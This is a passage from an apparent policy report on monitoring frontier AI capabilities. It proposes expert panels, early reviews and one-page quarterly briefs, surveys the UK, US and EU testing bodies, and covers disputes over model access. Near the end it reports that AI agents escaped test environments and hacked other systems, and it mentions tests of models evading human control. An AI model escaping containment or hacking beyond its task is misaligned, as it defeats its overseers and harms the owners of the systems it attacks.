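| Job | Who does it | How often |
| --- | --- | --- |
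| Choose questions and thresholds | Departments, helped by a small central unit | Every three years, with additions at any time |
| Run tests and keep the record | A national AI institute or a contractor | Within two weeks of each major release |
| Answer questions that have no good test | A panel of about 30 experts | Monthly, for 15 minutes |
| Interpret the evidence | Eight members of the panel | Quarterly, for two hours |
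| Carry out an early review | The central unit, the department and two or three experts | Within two weeks of a trigger |
| Check the record and score past forecasts | An audit office or other outside body | Yearly |

The regular panel work would take about 150 hours of expert time a year, or roughly a month's work for one person. The panel should report where its members disagree instead of giving only an average. Ojanen and colleagues designed their survey to show disagreement, and let new people join in the second round to widen the range of views. They dropped ranking questions after the first round because respondents found some hard to answer and thought many of the options were equally important.

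An early review should end with a decision to leave the policy alone, to change the threshold or the test, or to start a response the department has already prepared. In mathematics, o3's jump in December 2024 would have been a good reason for a review. A sensible outcome would have been to start testing models on unsolved problems at once, which could have filled the gap in the record long before September 2026.

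The people who set a threshold shouldn't also decide whether a model has crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises US Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, for allowing this. The order creates a secret threshold for hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets it and makes the final ruling on each model. The Federation would have government-sponsored research centres such as MITRE's, which don't depend on money from AI developers, assess models, while leaving the decision to the agencies. An extra assessor takes time, but the centres already have the staff and secure buildings.

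Governments should also announce publication dates a year ahead, as statistics offices do for inflation figures, so that everyone can see when a brief is missing.

A quarterly brief should fit on one page. It can show the current answer to all 15 questions in a narrow strip, then use the rest of the space for the one or two answers that have changed. An entry on hacking for December 2026 might look like this:

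| Part of the entry | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Decision affected | Whether to bring forward the safeguard requirement |
| Current answer | Present: AI can break into a well-defended simulated network without help |
| Evidence | Two OpenAI models solved AISI's hardest range in every completed run, with safeguards disabled |
| Change | An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it |
| Main uncertainty | Whether the models would do as well against a real company |
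| Forecast | Open-weight models could match this in 4–7 months if the recent gap holds |
| Next step | Early review under way, with a recommendation due in two weeks |

The page should also list any corrections to earlier briefs and the questions on which the only evidence is expert opinion. A quarterly brief is frequent enough for most purposes, as long as surprises prompt an early review. If task length doubles every 4 months, it grows about 1.7-fold between quarterly briefs and 8-fold between annual reports.

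### What the existing bodies do

Four public efforts already do parts of this job. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Body | Method | Frequency | Access to unreleased models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AISI, UK | Its own tests, attacks on safeguards, and studies with people | About one post a week in 2026, and a first trends report in December 2025 | Voluntary |
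| CAISSI, US | Its own tests | Has stopped publishing | Voluntary |
| European Commission | Evaluations under the AI Act | Case by case | Legal powers since August 2026 |
| *International AI Safety Report* | Review of existing research | Yearly, with two updates after the 2025 edition | None of its own |

The AI Security Institute (AISI) comes closest to the combined design. Its trends report covers a fixed list of subjects, including hacking, chemistry and biology, and the ability to evade human control. Between November 2023 and the report's publication, AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems, usually running each task ten times per model. It warns that the report isn't a forecast and may generally underestimate what models can do.

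The trends report also shows why a running record needs frequent summaries. It gave roughly eight months as an upper bound on the doubling time for the length of cyber tasks AI can complete. Two months later, AISI estimated 4.7 months. An official who used the report's figure throughout 2026 would have expected task length to grow to about 2.8 times its starting value over the year, but the newer estimate implied 5.9 times. AISI published that estimate on its blog, but a busy official is more likely to have kept the report.

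The *International AI Safety Report* had the same problem on a larger scale. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, published in Transformer, says the field moves "far too fast for a single annual report". The report's team responded with shorter Key Updates. The first came out on 15 October 2025, nine months after the January report, according to *First key update* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. Between the two publications, models had reached gold-medal level at the olympiad.

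The report's strengths are its independence and broad support. Bengio and colleagues had full discretion over the content of the 2026 edition, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. These strengths make it a good yearly check on whether a government is asking the right questions, but it comes out too slowly to answer urgent ones.

One director of the US centre lasted less than a week in April 2026, and the next resigned in July. ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent leader, that its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that Congress had been asking since August why the centre had stopped publishing its assessments. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more money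 and influence.

Other US testing continues, but some of it is secret. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August without releasing it. NIST, the centre's parent institute, has also started the AI Technology Evaluation programme. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the programme will grade models on exclusive data, which should make it harder for developers to train on the questions.

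### Access, and who can withdraw it

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on the goodwill of American companies. That goodwill came under political pressure in September 2026, when the US government wanted to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI did, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) reports that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model.

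The US government had reversed its position by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. The interruption was short, but capabilities were rising quickly at the time. A government that relied entirely on early access would have had a gap in its record. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by members of the UK Parliament, listed the lack of legal powers to access models among the gaps in British regulation.

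The European Commission does have such powers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) explains that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the AI Act, a scientific panel can also alert the Commission to a possible systemic risk, which could prompt an evaluation. This is much like the early review in the combined design, but without a regular supply of test results, the panel may not know when to alert the Commission.

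Executive order 14409 takes a middle course. Under it, the government asks participating companies to provide a model that meets the secret threshold up to 30 days before its first release to selected partners. Thirty days is enough for most tests, but not for a trial with human participants, such as the eight-week one in biology.

### Whether findings have changed decisions

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its Mythos and Fable models because of concerns about hacking. CAISI, the US centre set up to measure AI capabilities, seems to have had little to do with that decision. A Ukrainian news article, *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), notes that it wasn't central to the affair. The department lifted the restriction by the end of the month, after the commerce secretary said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security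 plans.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was next. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI limited the first preview to trusted partners because the government wanted time to assess the model. OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July. The restriction came before the assessment, and there is no public record of what the assessment found or whether it affected the release. With a threshold agreed beforehand, OpenAI would have known what to expect, and outsiders could have judged whether the delay was justified.

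AISI's influence is easier to trace, though it is mostly on companies and official advice. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release, giving developers a chance to fix them. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience in the same week that AISI reported the Zero Energy results. AISI's directors can also take their concerns to the top of government, as they did in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), published on 30 November. But no British law or binding rule clearly resulted from a particular AISI test.

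In Europe, incidents seem to have mattered more than test scores. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The *International AI Safety Report* makes no policy recommendations, so any effect it had on decisions would be hard to show.

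A government that sets up a combined system could make the system's influence on decisions much easier to check. Each brief already names the decision it bears on, so the department could reply in writing within a month, saying what it will do differently and why. After two years, the audit office could count the briefs that led to a change. If almost none did, the government should change the questions before spending more on tests.
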